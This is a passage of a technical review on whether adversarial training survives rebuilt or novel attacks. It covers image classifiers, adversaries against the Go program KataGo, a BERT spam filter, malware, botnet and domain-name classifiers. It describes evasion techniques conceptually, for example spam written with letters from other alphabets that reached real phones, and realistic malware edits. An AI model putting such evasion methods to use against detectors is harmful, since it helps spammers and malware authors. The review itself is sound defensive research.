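Rerunning an old attack's search on the hardened network's own weights can make the attack much more effective, even without improving the search. This lowered the accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 86.0% to 50.0%.

A classifier with two inputs shows how training can defeat the original attack but leave the network just as vulnerable to a rebuilt one. Suppose the classifier gives its inputs weights of 3 and 1 and gives a cat picture a score of 1, where any score above zero means "cat". An attacker who can change each input by 0.3 lowers both, which reduces the score by 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.2 and makes the answer wrong. Training on the altered picture might change the weights to −3 and 1 while keeping the clean picture's score at 1. The altered picture now scores 1 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.6,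 but an attacker who raises the first input and lowers the second again reduces the clean picture's score by 1.2 and makes the answer wrong.

If the trainer makes a new example after every update, reversing a weight no longer helps, because the alteration in the next example reverses too. The loss falls only if the weights shrink, for instance to 2 and 1, so that the worst alteration lowers the picture's score by 0.9, to 0.1. New examples still close the gap only partly, because they include only the alterations that the training attack finds.

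Many experiments use a schedule between these extremes. The researchers harden a network on a large batch of examples from one attack, rebuild the attack against the hardened network, and sometimes repeat the cycle.

### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on most of the images it is added to. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, trained a small network, the generator, to turn ten random numbers into such a pattern. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They trained the generator on 10,000 artificial images instead of real photographs, making each image by altering random noise until the target network was confident that it showed a given class.

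The success rate is the share of ImageNet validation images whose predicted class changes when the pattern is added. It started at 75.28%, which matches the paper's figure for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. Random noise of the same size changed the prediction on about 10% of images.

Mopuri and colleagues then trained the network for two epochs on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, and the generator's success rate fell to 62.51%. When they retrained the generator against the hardened network, the rate rose to 68.72%, recovering about half of the 12.8 points it had lost. As an AMR, the benefit of the training was 17% against the old generator and 9% against the new one. They repeated the cycle several times and report that the network never became significantly more robust.

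The gain was small even before the rebuild, and two epochs is a short training run. The experiment is better evidence that a rebuilt attack can regain effectiveness than that universal perturbations are hard to defend against.

### Rendered scenes

Retraining worked much better in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), where the attacks change a three-dimensional scene instead of the pixels. A renderer turns a model of an object, such as a bus or a helmet, into an image, and a network sorts the image into one of twelve classes. Because the renderer is differentiable, the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss back through the image to the camera angle and the object's shape, and change those.

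Jain and colleagues adapted three pixel attacks in this way: an iterative version of FGSM, plain gradient descent, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error. To harden a network, they replaced half of its training images with altered ones made on the undefended network and retrained it for 20 epochs. They then tested it on the old examples and on new ones made by rerunning each attack on the retrained network. In the table, the number before each arrow is accuracy on the old examples, and the number after it is accuracy on the new ones.

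| Network | Retrained on | Iterative FGSM | Gradient descent | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | nothing | 54.7% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| VGG-16 | iterative FGSM | 93.6% → 79.7% | 95.5% → 87.1% | 90.7% → 81.9% |
| VGG-16 | gradient descent | 93.9% → 83.6% | 94.6% → 91.0% | 92.8% → 79.7% |
| VGG-16 | Carlini–Wagner | 94.2% → 88.4% | 95.9% → 91.8% | 95.0% → 87.9% |
| ResNet-50 | nothing | 46.9% | 61.2% | 69.8% |
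| ResNet-50 | iterative FGSM | 94.6% → 50.0% | 93.8% → 33.1% | 94.1% → 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | gradient descent | 91.4% → 77.1% | 94.7% → 56.9% | 94.0% → 86.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Carlini–Wagner | 89.1% → 73.3% | 92.5% → 58.6% | 95.5% → 71.1% |

VGG-16 lost some accuracy in every rerun but kept most of its gain. After retraining on gradient-descent examples, for instance, it classified 83.6% of images correctly under a new iterative FGSM attack, compared with 54.7% for the undefended network. The reruns used only 232 images, which is enough to rule out chance for a 29-point difference but not for differences of a few points between the retrained networks.

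ResNet-50 is a different story. On old examples it looks just as well hardened as VGG-16, with every score between 89% and 96%. When the attacks are rerun, its scores range from 33% to 86%. The version retrained on iterative FGSM falls from 93.8% to 33.1% under gradient descent, far below the 61.2% of the undefended network. Of the nine combinations, three show a clear gain over the undefended network, one shows a clear loss, and most of the rest are within the range of chance. Jain and colleagues write that ResNet-50 follows a similar trend, but that is true only of the old examples. (Their table of ResNet-50 reruns repeats VGG-16's scores for the undefended network, apparently by mistake, so the baseline here comes from their larger test of 3,670 images.)

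VGG-16 appeared to harden better than ResNet-50, but the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of step size, which was about three times as large in the attacks on ResNet-50. If the step sizes are in radians, five steps of iterative FGSM could turn the camera by up to 43° for VGG-16 and up to 129° for ResNet-50, so the retrained ResNet-50 had many more views to cope with.

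The number of possible alterations probably also explains much of the difference between VGG-16's result and that of Mopuri and colleagues. A universal perturbation for a 224 × 224 colour image consists of about 150,000 values. In the rendered scenes, most of the damage came from the camera angle. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, changing only the angle cut the undefended VGG-16's accuracy to 54.3%, while changing only the object's shape cut it to 89.2%. A few thousand altered training images can cover a limited range of camera angles fairly well, so a new search has few unfamiliar views to find. The retraining was also ten times as long and used 12 classes instead of 1,000.

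VGG-16's result is probably too favourable, though, because the attacks were weak. Jain and colleagues also tried a gradient-free search that tested five evenly spaced camera angles per image, each within 43° of the original, and kept a damaging one if it found any. This cut the undefended VGG-16 to 27.4%, while the best gradient attack only cut it to 48.5%, so the gradient attacks evidently missed many damaging views. Rerunning the five-angle search on the retrained networks would have been a harder test.

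### Thirty rounds against a generator of digits

If one round of retraining leaves errors behind, more rounds might eventually remove them. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* with an attack that generates handwritten digits from scratch. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The attack fine-tunes a trained generator so that its digits still look real but the target classifier misclassifies them.

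In each round, the researchers reset the generator to its original state and fine-tuned it for 5,000 steps against the current classifier. They then added 80,000 of its digits to a growing pool and trained the classifier on the whole pool until it classified almost all of it correctly. By the thirtieth round, the pool held 2.4 million generated digits.

In each of the first few rounds, and still 30 rounds in, fine-tuning the generator brought the share of digits that fooled the classifier to over 80%. The classifier could handle the digits from earlier rounds, but the generator kept producing new kinds that fooled it.

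The attack's 80% success rate is probably too high, because nobody checked by eye whether these digits still showed the intended number. In a separate experiment on another classifier, Dunn and colleagues asked people to label the digits that had fooled it, and their labels matched the intended number about 80% of the time. If that also held here, the true success rate was nearer 64%, and the defence still failed.

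An earlier attack by Song and colleagues also used a generator, but kept it fixed and searched only for an input that would make it produce a misleading digit. Adversarial training quickly defeated that attack. Dunn and colleagues attribute the contrast to their generator's ability to adapt, which is plausible because a fixed generator can produce only a limited range of digits. But the classifier also received new examples at every training step against Song's attack, and only once per round against the adaptive generator. This difference could explain part of the contrast, and testing whether it does would require an experiment that supplies new examples from an adaptive generator at every step.

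### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The most thorough study of rebuilt attacks uses the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

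KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. With 64 visits or more, it plays better than any human.

Wang and colleagues had already found a way to beat KataGo. They trained an adversary, a small network, by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights or gradients. It learned the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it, and even a novice can learn the defence, which is to capture the group inside the ring first.

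The table gives the adversaries' win rates against KataGo before and after each defence. The adversaries always searched with 600 visits.

| Defence | Adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
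| Hand-built positions (December 2023) | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| More positions (May 2024) | the same retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| More positions (May 2024) | new "big" cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| More positions (May 2024) | new "big" cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds | ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | "atari" cyclic | 512 | 81% |
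| Nine rounds | "atari" cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | "stall" cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds | "stall" cyclic | 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer, not hardened | original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer, not hardened | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

### Hand-built positions

KataGo learns by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developer started 0.08% of these games from hand-built positions that contained the cyclic trap, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. After a year of this training, the original adversary no longer won any games.

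Tseng and colleagues then retrained a cyclic adversary against the hardened network, and the adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. To encourage exploration, they trained another adversary from an earlier starting point, and it learned a different attack, luring KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit in a spot where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift" adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

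In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both adversaries to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero, and the retrained cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary, which builds larger rings, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Testing only the earlier adversaries would therefore have overstated the defense's success. The new adversary's training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's had taken. Including the earlier training it inherited, the adversary's total was 9% of KataGo's.

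The defence had some lasting effect. The 75% win rate is below the original adversary's 97%, and the cyclic adversary from the previous round had come to rely on nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had left it fewer shapes that worked. The study didn't attack the larger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing in May 2024.

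### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and the adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its practice games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the defender and retrained the adversary to beat it.

In each round, the defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But after nine rounds, a newly retrained adversary still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

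All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These details matter little to a human defender. The network had learned to deal with each variant but not with cyclic attacks in general.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other wastes its first few moves by passing, and its win rate fell from 91% to 5%. More search did not make the hardened system safe from the ninth-round adversary, which still won 42% of games when the defender used 16 times as many visits as 4,096. The researchers might have missed this if they had tested only the other two.

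It isn't clear why some adversaries keep winning when the defender searches more. All of them had trained only against defenders that searched modestly. The most durable ones had usually trained more, or started from an adversary that could already beat a deeply searching opponent, but Tseng and colleagues point out exceptions. Progress in training is also unpredictable. The original adversary hardly improved for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a winning strategy.

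The same problem appeared within the nine rounds. The defenders of rounds five, six and eight looked robust because the adversaries of those rounds did poorly against them, but the ninth-round adversary beat those defenders too, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck during training.

Whether attack or defence takes more compute depends on whether the defender's original Go training is counted. The ninth-round adversary's total training used 26% as much compute as the defender's, but most of the defender's compute went into learning to play Go. For the nine rounds alone, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Stopping a known attack therefore took far less compute than finding the next one. That would favour the defender if a modest number of attacks covered all the possibilities, but after nine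 there was no sign that new attacks were running out.

The hardening also made the program weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo from 2022 won 66% of its games against the hardened version. Adversarially trained image classifiers similarly lose accuracy on clean images.

### A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo's network is convolutional, and its developer had suggested that this might be the cause of the problem. Convolutions work on neighbouring points, so the network might have learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. A vision transformer isn't restricted to neighbouring points.

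Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a 16-layer transformer and trained it from scratch through self-play. It was slower to train and weaker with the same amount of search. They estimate it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against one at 512 visits. A cyclic adversary retrained against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the self-play training that all these programs share, since a program that only plays against itself may never encounter a ring of stones that tests its evaluation. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would behave differently.

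This part of the study didn't use adversarial training, so it can't show whether a transformer would gain more from hardening than a convolutional network does. The 78% is also not directly comparable with the 56% or 42% for the hardened programs, because the transformer is a weaker player at the same number of visits. Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ResTNet, a hybrid of convolutions and a transformer, on a set of known cyclic positions. It made fewer mistakes than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. Those positions are a first-generation test, and the Go results above are good reason to run a second-generation test too.

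### From a game player to a classifier

The part of KataGo that fails is close to a classifier. It estimates which side will win from a given board, and the attack leads it to boards where the estimate is badly wrong. Go seems a favourable case for the defender, because the attacker can make only legal moves, KataGo normally plays far better than any human, and nothing in the rules forces a trade-off between playing well in general and playing well against an adversary. Robustness was still very hard to achieve, which is bad news for other domains.

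But win rates in Go can't be compared directly with attack success rates on image classifiers. A win rate is measured over whole games of hundreds of moves, in which the defender can respond and search ahead, while an attack success rate counts single wrong answers. Go also has no perturbation budget. The attacker can build a ring of any size, which allows far more freedom than changing each pixel by at most 8/255. In this respect the Go adversaries are more like the digit generator of Dunn and colleagues than like PGD.

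The training schedules differ as well. Retraining a Go adversary takes hundreds of GPU-days, so it can't be repeated after every update of the defender. An image attack takes only a few gradient computations, so training can use fresh examples at every step. The Go study is therefore strong evidence about training on fixed examples and hardening in rounds, but much weaker evidence about the standard method for images. KataGo's developer also used the trap positions in less than 1% of the practice games, whereas image experiments typically make at least a fifth of the training data adversarial.

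### Hardened networks as surrogates

All the rebuilt attacks so far needed some access to the hardened network, even if only the ability to query it. An attacker without that access can use a hardened surrogate instead, and Awad and colleagues measured how much this helps. From their 36 architectures, all trained on ImageNet, they chose four as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a hardened and an undefended version.

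The attack, called MIG, follows gradients averaged over progressively brighter versions of an image, which makes its alterations transfer better than those of PGD. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images.

| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The hardened targets are 15 points more accurate than the undefended ones when the attacker prepares the examples on undefended surrogates, but 13 points less accurate when the surrogates are hardened. The same adversarial training can therefore appear clearly beneficial or clearly harmful, depending on which surrogates the attacker used.

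The pattern holds for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. When surrogate and target were both hardened, the target's accuracy averaged 9.0% for attacks from one convolutional network to another and 12.0% for attacks from one transformer to another. Hardened surrogates also lowered accuracy more than unhardened ones when the attack crossed from one family to the other, in either direction.

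Awad and colleagues think this happens because hardened networks rely on similar features. In one example, a map of the pixels that mattered most to a hardened network highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an undefended network of the same design relied on the feathers and patches of background. An alteration that disguises the body should mislead any network that relies on the body. The explanation is plausible, but a few such maps are weak evidence for it.

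A bigger concern is that the networks were hardened with a perturbation budget of 2/255 but attacked with one of 16/255. The 13.2% is therefore weak evidence of how they would do within their own threat model. But the large budget alone doesn't explain the direction of the effect, which also appears in the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, where training and attack had the same budget.

### Where the gain survived

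Universal perturbations are sometimes easier to train away than Mopuri and colleagues found. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, used the defences' own gradients to rebuild a universal attack against several defended versions of ResNet-152, a very deep convolutional network. The undefended network classified 27.0% of the attacked ImageNet images correctly. A network with standard adversarial training classified 63.5% correctly, so most of its protection didn't depend on the attacker using old patterns.

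Standard adversarial training has an advantage against universal attacks because it searches for the worst alteration of each image separately, while a universal attack has to use one pattern for all of them. Any universal pattern within the budget is also an alteration that the per-image search could have chosen, so the network had trained against a more flexible attacker than the one it faced in the test. Gains have survived most reliably under this condition.

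Borkar and colleagues' own defence scored 73.1%, not far below the 79% that the undefended network reaches on clean images. The defence leaves the original network unchanged and adds small blocks of layers that repair the most vulnerable half of the signals in up to six of the network's layers. The researchers trained these blocks on clean and perturbed images, then continued with new perturbations made against the defence itself.

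A test on CaffeNet, an older and smaller network, shows the value of that last step. An earlier defence called PRN, which puts a correcting network in front of the classifier, works well against old patterns, raising accuracy on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images from 60% to 94% of the clean level. But when Borkar and colleagues rebuilt the attack with access to PRN's gradients, it changed the prediction on 87% of images, compared with 90% for the undefended network. Against their own defence, which includes additional training on new perturbations, the rebuilt attack reached only 42%, even after 600 passes through the attacker's data. The two defences also differ in design, so the extra training may not explain the whole gap.

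Training on new examples is not enough if the attacker can always find a different attack. The Go defender trained against a new adversary in each of nine rounds, and the digit classifier against a new generator in each of thirty, but neither became safe. Gains lasted better when the attacker had few options, as with VGG-16 and moderate changes of camera angle, or with the fixed generator of Song and colleagues. A small pixel budget also limits the attacker, but much less, and the network of Mądry and colleagues needed fresh examples at every training step to keep an accuracy of about 50%.

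A surviving gain also deserves more confidence the harder someone has tried to remove it. The 600 passes against Borkar and colleagues' defence are a serious attempt, but the five gradient steps against the rendered scenes are not. Even a serious attempt can miss a weakness. In Go, two well-trained adversaries won only 4% and 5% of their games at 4,096 visits against a defender that a third adversary beat 59% of the time.

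## Attacks of a kind the training did not include

An attacker who can't fool an adversarially trained network within the limits it trained on can alter the input in some other way. For example, if the network has learned to withstand a small change to every pixel, the attacker can make a large change to a few. Whether the training still helps seems to depend mostly on how much the new alterations overlap with those used in training.

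### What two norms allow

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images, which each consist of 3,072 colour values. On a scale of 0 to 255, they used an L∞ budget of 4 and an L1 budget of 2,000. The L∞ budget lets an attacker change every value by 4, for a total of 12,288, about six times the L1 budget. The L1 budget lets an attacker change seven values from 0 to 255, each by about 64 times the L∞ budget, or change every value by 0.65.

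The allowed L∞ and L1 regions barely overlap in 3,072 dimensions, although with only two values they would be a square and a diamond, which can share most of their area. A random point in the L∞ region has a total change of about 6,100, far over the L1 budget, and a random point in the L1 region almost always changes at least one value by more than 4, the L∞ limit. A network can therefore be right nearly everywhere in one region and wrong in much of the other.

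Which classifier is more robust also depends on the norm. Suppose one linear classifier has a single weight of 1 and another has 100 weights of 0.1. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 can change every input by 0.1, which lowers the first classifier's score by 0.1 and the second's by 1. An L1 attack with a budget of 1 is strongest when it changes only one input with the largest weight, which lowers the first score by 1 and the second by 0.1.

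### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can withstand both attacks. In their model of the data, each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which usually equals the class. It also has many weak features, each equal to a small number times the class, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 for class +1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.04 shifts the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, and the sign of the sum is then wrong 97.7% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can change the strong feature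 from 1 to −1, but the same budget applied to the weak features changes their sum by only 2.

No way of combining the features does better than guessing on average across the two attacks. When the L∞ attacker alters an example of class +1, the strong feature still points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. When the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an example of class −1, the result has exactly the same distribution. Any answer that is right for one of these inputs is wrong for the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks average at most 50%.

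L∞ robustness conflicts with resistance to small rotations and shifts for a similar reason. A shift hides the strong feature by moving it to another position among the weak ones. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, it could be in any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all 49 is safe from shifts but has to rely on the weak features, which the L∞ attack can reverse. The average error can be slightly below 50%, but its lower limit approaches 50% as the number of positions grows.

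The proof requires budgets large enough to reverse the weak features in one case and the strong feature in the other. It also assumes that the data has no features of intermediate strength, which excludes data with, for example, a few dozen moderately strong features. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real data is much more complicated, so the size of the conflict on photographs has to be measured in experiments.

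### What the conflict costs on real images

The table gives their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks.

| Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
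| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The best result under L1 alone was 66.2%, so a single network could reach that figure in the last column if there were no conflict. The best network trained on both attacks reached 61.1%, so the conflict lowered the result by about five points, a far smaller loss than in the proof. This network averaged 64.1% over the two attacks, whereas the toy data would have allowed at most 50%.

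Training against L1 attacks gives most of the L∞ robustness that L∞ training does, but L∞ training gives little robustness to L1 attacks. Architecture can reduce this weakness. In most of Singh and colleagues' networks, a convolutional stem improved robustness to both L1 and L2 attacks.

Rotations and shifts gave a similar result. The L∞-trained network classified only 8.7% of images correctly when the attacker could choose between an L∞ attack and a rotation of up to 30° combined with a small shift. Training on both attacks raised accuracy to 65.7%, compared with the 71.0% that L∞ training achieved against L∞ attacks alone.

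Handwritten digits were harder, although they are the simpler dataset. Three networks, each trained on one kind of attack, reached 91.1% accuracy under L∞, 78.5% under L1 and 71.8% under L2, but the best network trained on all three kinds reached only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this to gradient masking. Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of 0, and the L∞ budget was 0.3. The L∞-trained network had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, so an L∞ attack could not affect its output by changing black pixels. An L1 attack can raise a few pixels above 0.3, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so a gradient-based search has no information about which pixels to raise.

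The L∞-trained network scored 66.9% under a gradient-based L1 attack but 15.0% under one that doesn't use gradients, because gradient masking made the first attack less effective. The networks trained on all three kinds of attack also masked their gradients, so multi-step training can cause gradient masking, just as single-step training can.

### How different is different?

A seemingly minor change to an attack can defeat the training. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested a network that answers questions about a passage. They added a sentence to the end of the passage that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Training on such passages raised the network's score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from about 35% to 70%. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning and drew its fake answers from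 a different list, the score fell to about 39%, probably because the network had learned to ignore the last sentence.

Networks sometimes withstand larger differences between the training and test attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid translucent patterns of polygons over photographs and fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on them. A network fine-tuned on a single pattern of triangles correctly classified 87.2% of images from ten easy classes when they were overlaid with a denser pattern of hexagons at twice the opacity, compared with 26.2% for the original network. The fine-tuned networks also coped with rotated patterns and with polygons of up to 20 sides, but they did much worse on colour schemes they had not seen, even though a person would probably consider a new colour a smaller change.

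Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, retrained BERT, a language model they used as a spam filter, on spam altered by two attacks. One inserts a random letter into a typical spam word, and the other inserts invisible characters. The table compares how much spam this filter and a version trained on all nine attacks caught under the other seven.

| Attack | Undefended | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
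|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swap two letters | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Use a lookalike, such as 0 for o | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Use a related word | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Insert a space | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Reverse the text with control codes | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Use letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The first five attacks edit ordinary text, and the last two exploit how computers encode it. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection carries over within a family of attacks but not fully to a different family. The filter trained on two attacks comes within 2.3 points of full training on the first five attacks but misses a fifth of the spam with foreign letters.

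The undefended filter already caught at least 94% of spam under the first five attacks, so there was little left to gain. The two-attack training achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement for foreign letters and only half for inserted spaces. The attack families are also less distinct than they look, since the filter had trained on invisible characters, which exploit the encoding too. Foreign letters matter most to a spammer because they arrived intact when Salman and colleagues sent test messages to real phones, while the reversed text did not.

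### Malware, botnets and synonyms

Training on the attack one expects can be very slow. PGD takes 0.002 seconds to alter the numbers that a malware detector reads, but the result may not correspond to any working program. An attack called AIMED takes about 45 seconds per example because it edits the program itself and runs it in a sealed test environment to check that it still works. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on fast, unrealistic attacks like PGD protects against slower, realistic ones like AIMED.

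They did the same for two other tasks, classifying text and detecting traffic from botnets, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. For botnet traffic, the realistic attack, FENCE, keeps related figures consistent, such as the numbers of packets and bytes. For text, the low-compute attack misspells words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attacks.

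| Task | Undefended | Trained on the cheap attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

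Training on examples that took little computation to generate was useless for malware, fully effective for botnets and somewhat helpful for text. Quadrupling the number of these examples for malware left accuracy the same, and training four times as long on misspelled text never matched the synonym training. More realistic malware examples, from another attack that respected many of the known rules for program files, didn't help either, giving 75.75% accuracy.

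Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction and size of the alterations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, PGD's and AIMED's alterations scored 0.39, while PGD's and FENCE's scored 0.88 to 0.97. AIMED's alterations were also much larger, averaging 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program that the detector recognised, compared with 0.02 times for PGD's.

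The botnet result also fits a simpler explanation. FENCE and PGD had the same L2 budget, but FENCE had extra constraints, so PGD could make every change that FENCE could. Training against the less restricted attack also protected against the more restricted one, as it did for universal perturbations. AIMED's changes, by contrast, were far outside the region PGD had searched.

Direction alone can't explain the results, because the misspellings and synonyms gave only partial protection even though they scored 0.89 to 0.92, about as high as the botnet attacks. The synonym attack covered a wider range of alterations, which may account for the difference. Training on it also raised accuracy on offensive tweets under a second synonym attack, PWWS, from 18.5% to 45.0%.

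Two of these results call for caution. The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradients, so the researchers had to make the PGD examples on a neural network instead. This substitution could explain some of the failure. The perfect botnet scores were measured against a single gradient-based attack, which gradient masking could have defeated.

### Malicious domain names

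Even training on many attacks together can stop some and have no effect on others. Infected computers often find their controller by trying thousands of automatically generated domain names, which a classifier can spot by their spelling. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) built 32 white-box attacks on such a classifier. Most alter the numerical vectors that the network uses for letters, then round the result to a valid domain name.

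Training on the finished names cut the success rate of a group of attacks based on the Carlini–Wagner method from as much as 98% to at most 32%, but one version of PGD still succeeded 100% of the time. The training had included both kinds of attack, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure. Training on the vectors instead worked better against many of the PGD attacks but left some Carlini–Wagner attacks with success rates of up to 98%. Alternating between the two gave the best average, but HotFlip, which swaps individual letters, still succeeded 96% of the time.

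Drichel and colleagues also tested the classifier with name generators it had not been trained on. The table gives the share of malicious names it missed. The first two rows are averages over five training runs, and the last three come from one of those runs.

| Generator | Undefended | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the letter i until the name is 48 characters long | 96.0% | 2.4% |
| Replaces about half the characters with hyphens | 99.9% | 40.0% |
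| DeepDGA | 25% | 18% |
| DeceptionDGA | 74% | 74% |
| KhaosDGA | 79% | 80% |

The researchers designed the first two generators after noticing that their white-box attacks produced many long names and hyphens. The hardened classifier's training had therefore covered both weaknesses, though not these generators. Training on 32 attacks gave no protection against DeceptionDGA and KhaosDGA, which came from other research groups and presumably exploit other weaknesses.

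### When transfer works in one direction

Training on attack A may protect against attack B even if training on B doesn't protect against A. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*. Their attack, RLAB, trains a program by trial and error to choose which small patches of an image to distort. They retrained a ResNet-50 on examples from one of three attacks (RLAB and the older SimBA and Square Attack), then tested it with the other two. The table gives error rates.

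| Trained on | Attacked with | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAB | SimBA | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| SimBA | RLAB | 88.6% | 75.0% |
| RLAB | Square Attack | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Square Attack | RLAB | 97.8% | 75.0% |
| SimBA | Square Attack | 55.8% | 32.8% |
| Square Attack | SimBA | 99.8% | 2.2% |

The difference between the first two rows may arise because RLAB examples are much better training material than SimBA examples, or because RLAB is the stronger attack and would cause more errors whatever the network had trained on. Sarkar and colleagues give no error rates for an undefended network under the same test, so the two figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

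Comparing two kinds of training under the same attack is more informative. Under Square Attack, the RLAB-trained network did only about four points better than the SimBA-trained one on both datasets. Under SimBA, the RLAB-trained network did 92 points better than the Square-trained one on CIFAR-10 but less than one point better on Caltech-101. RLAB training was never worse in these comparisons, but its advantage varied too much to support a general claim. The L1 and L∞ results above are clearer evidence that robustness transfers unevenly between attacks, because both attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%.

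### Training on several kinds at once

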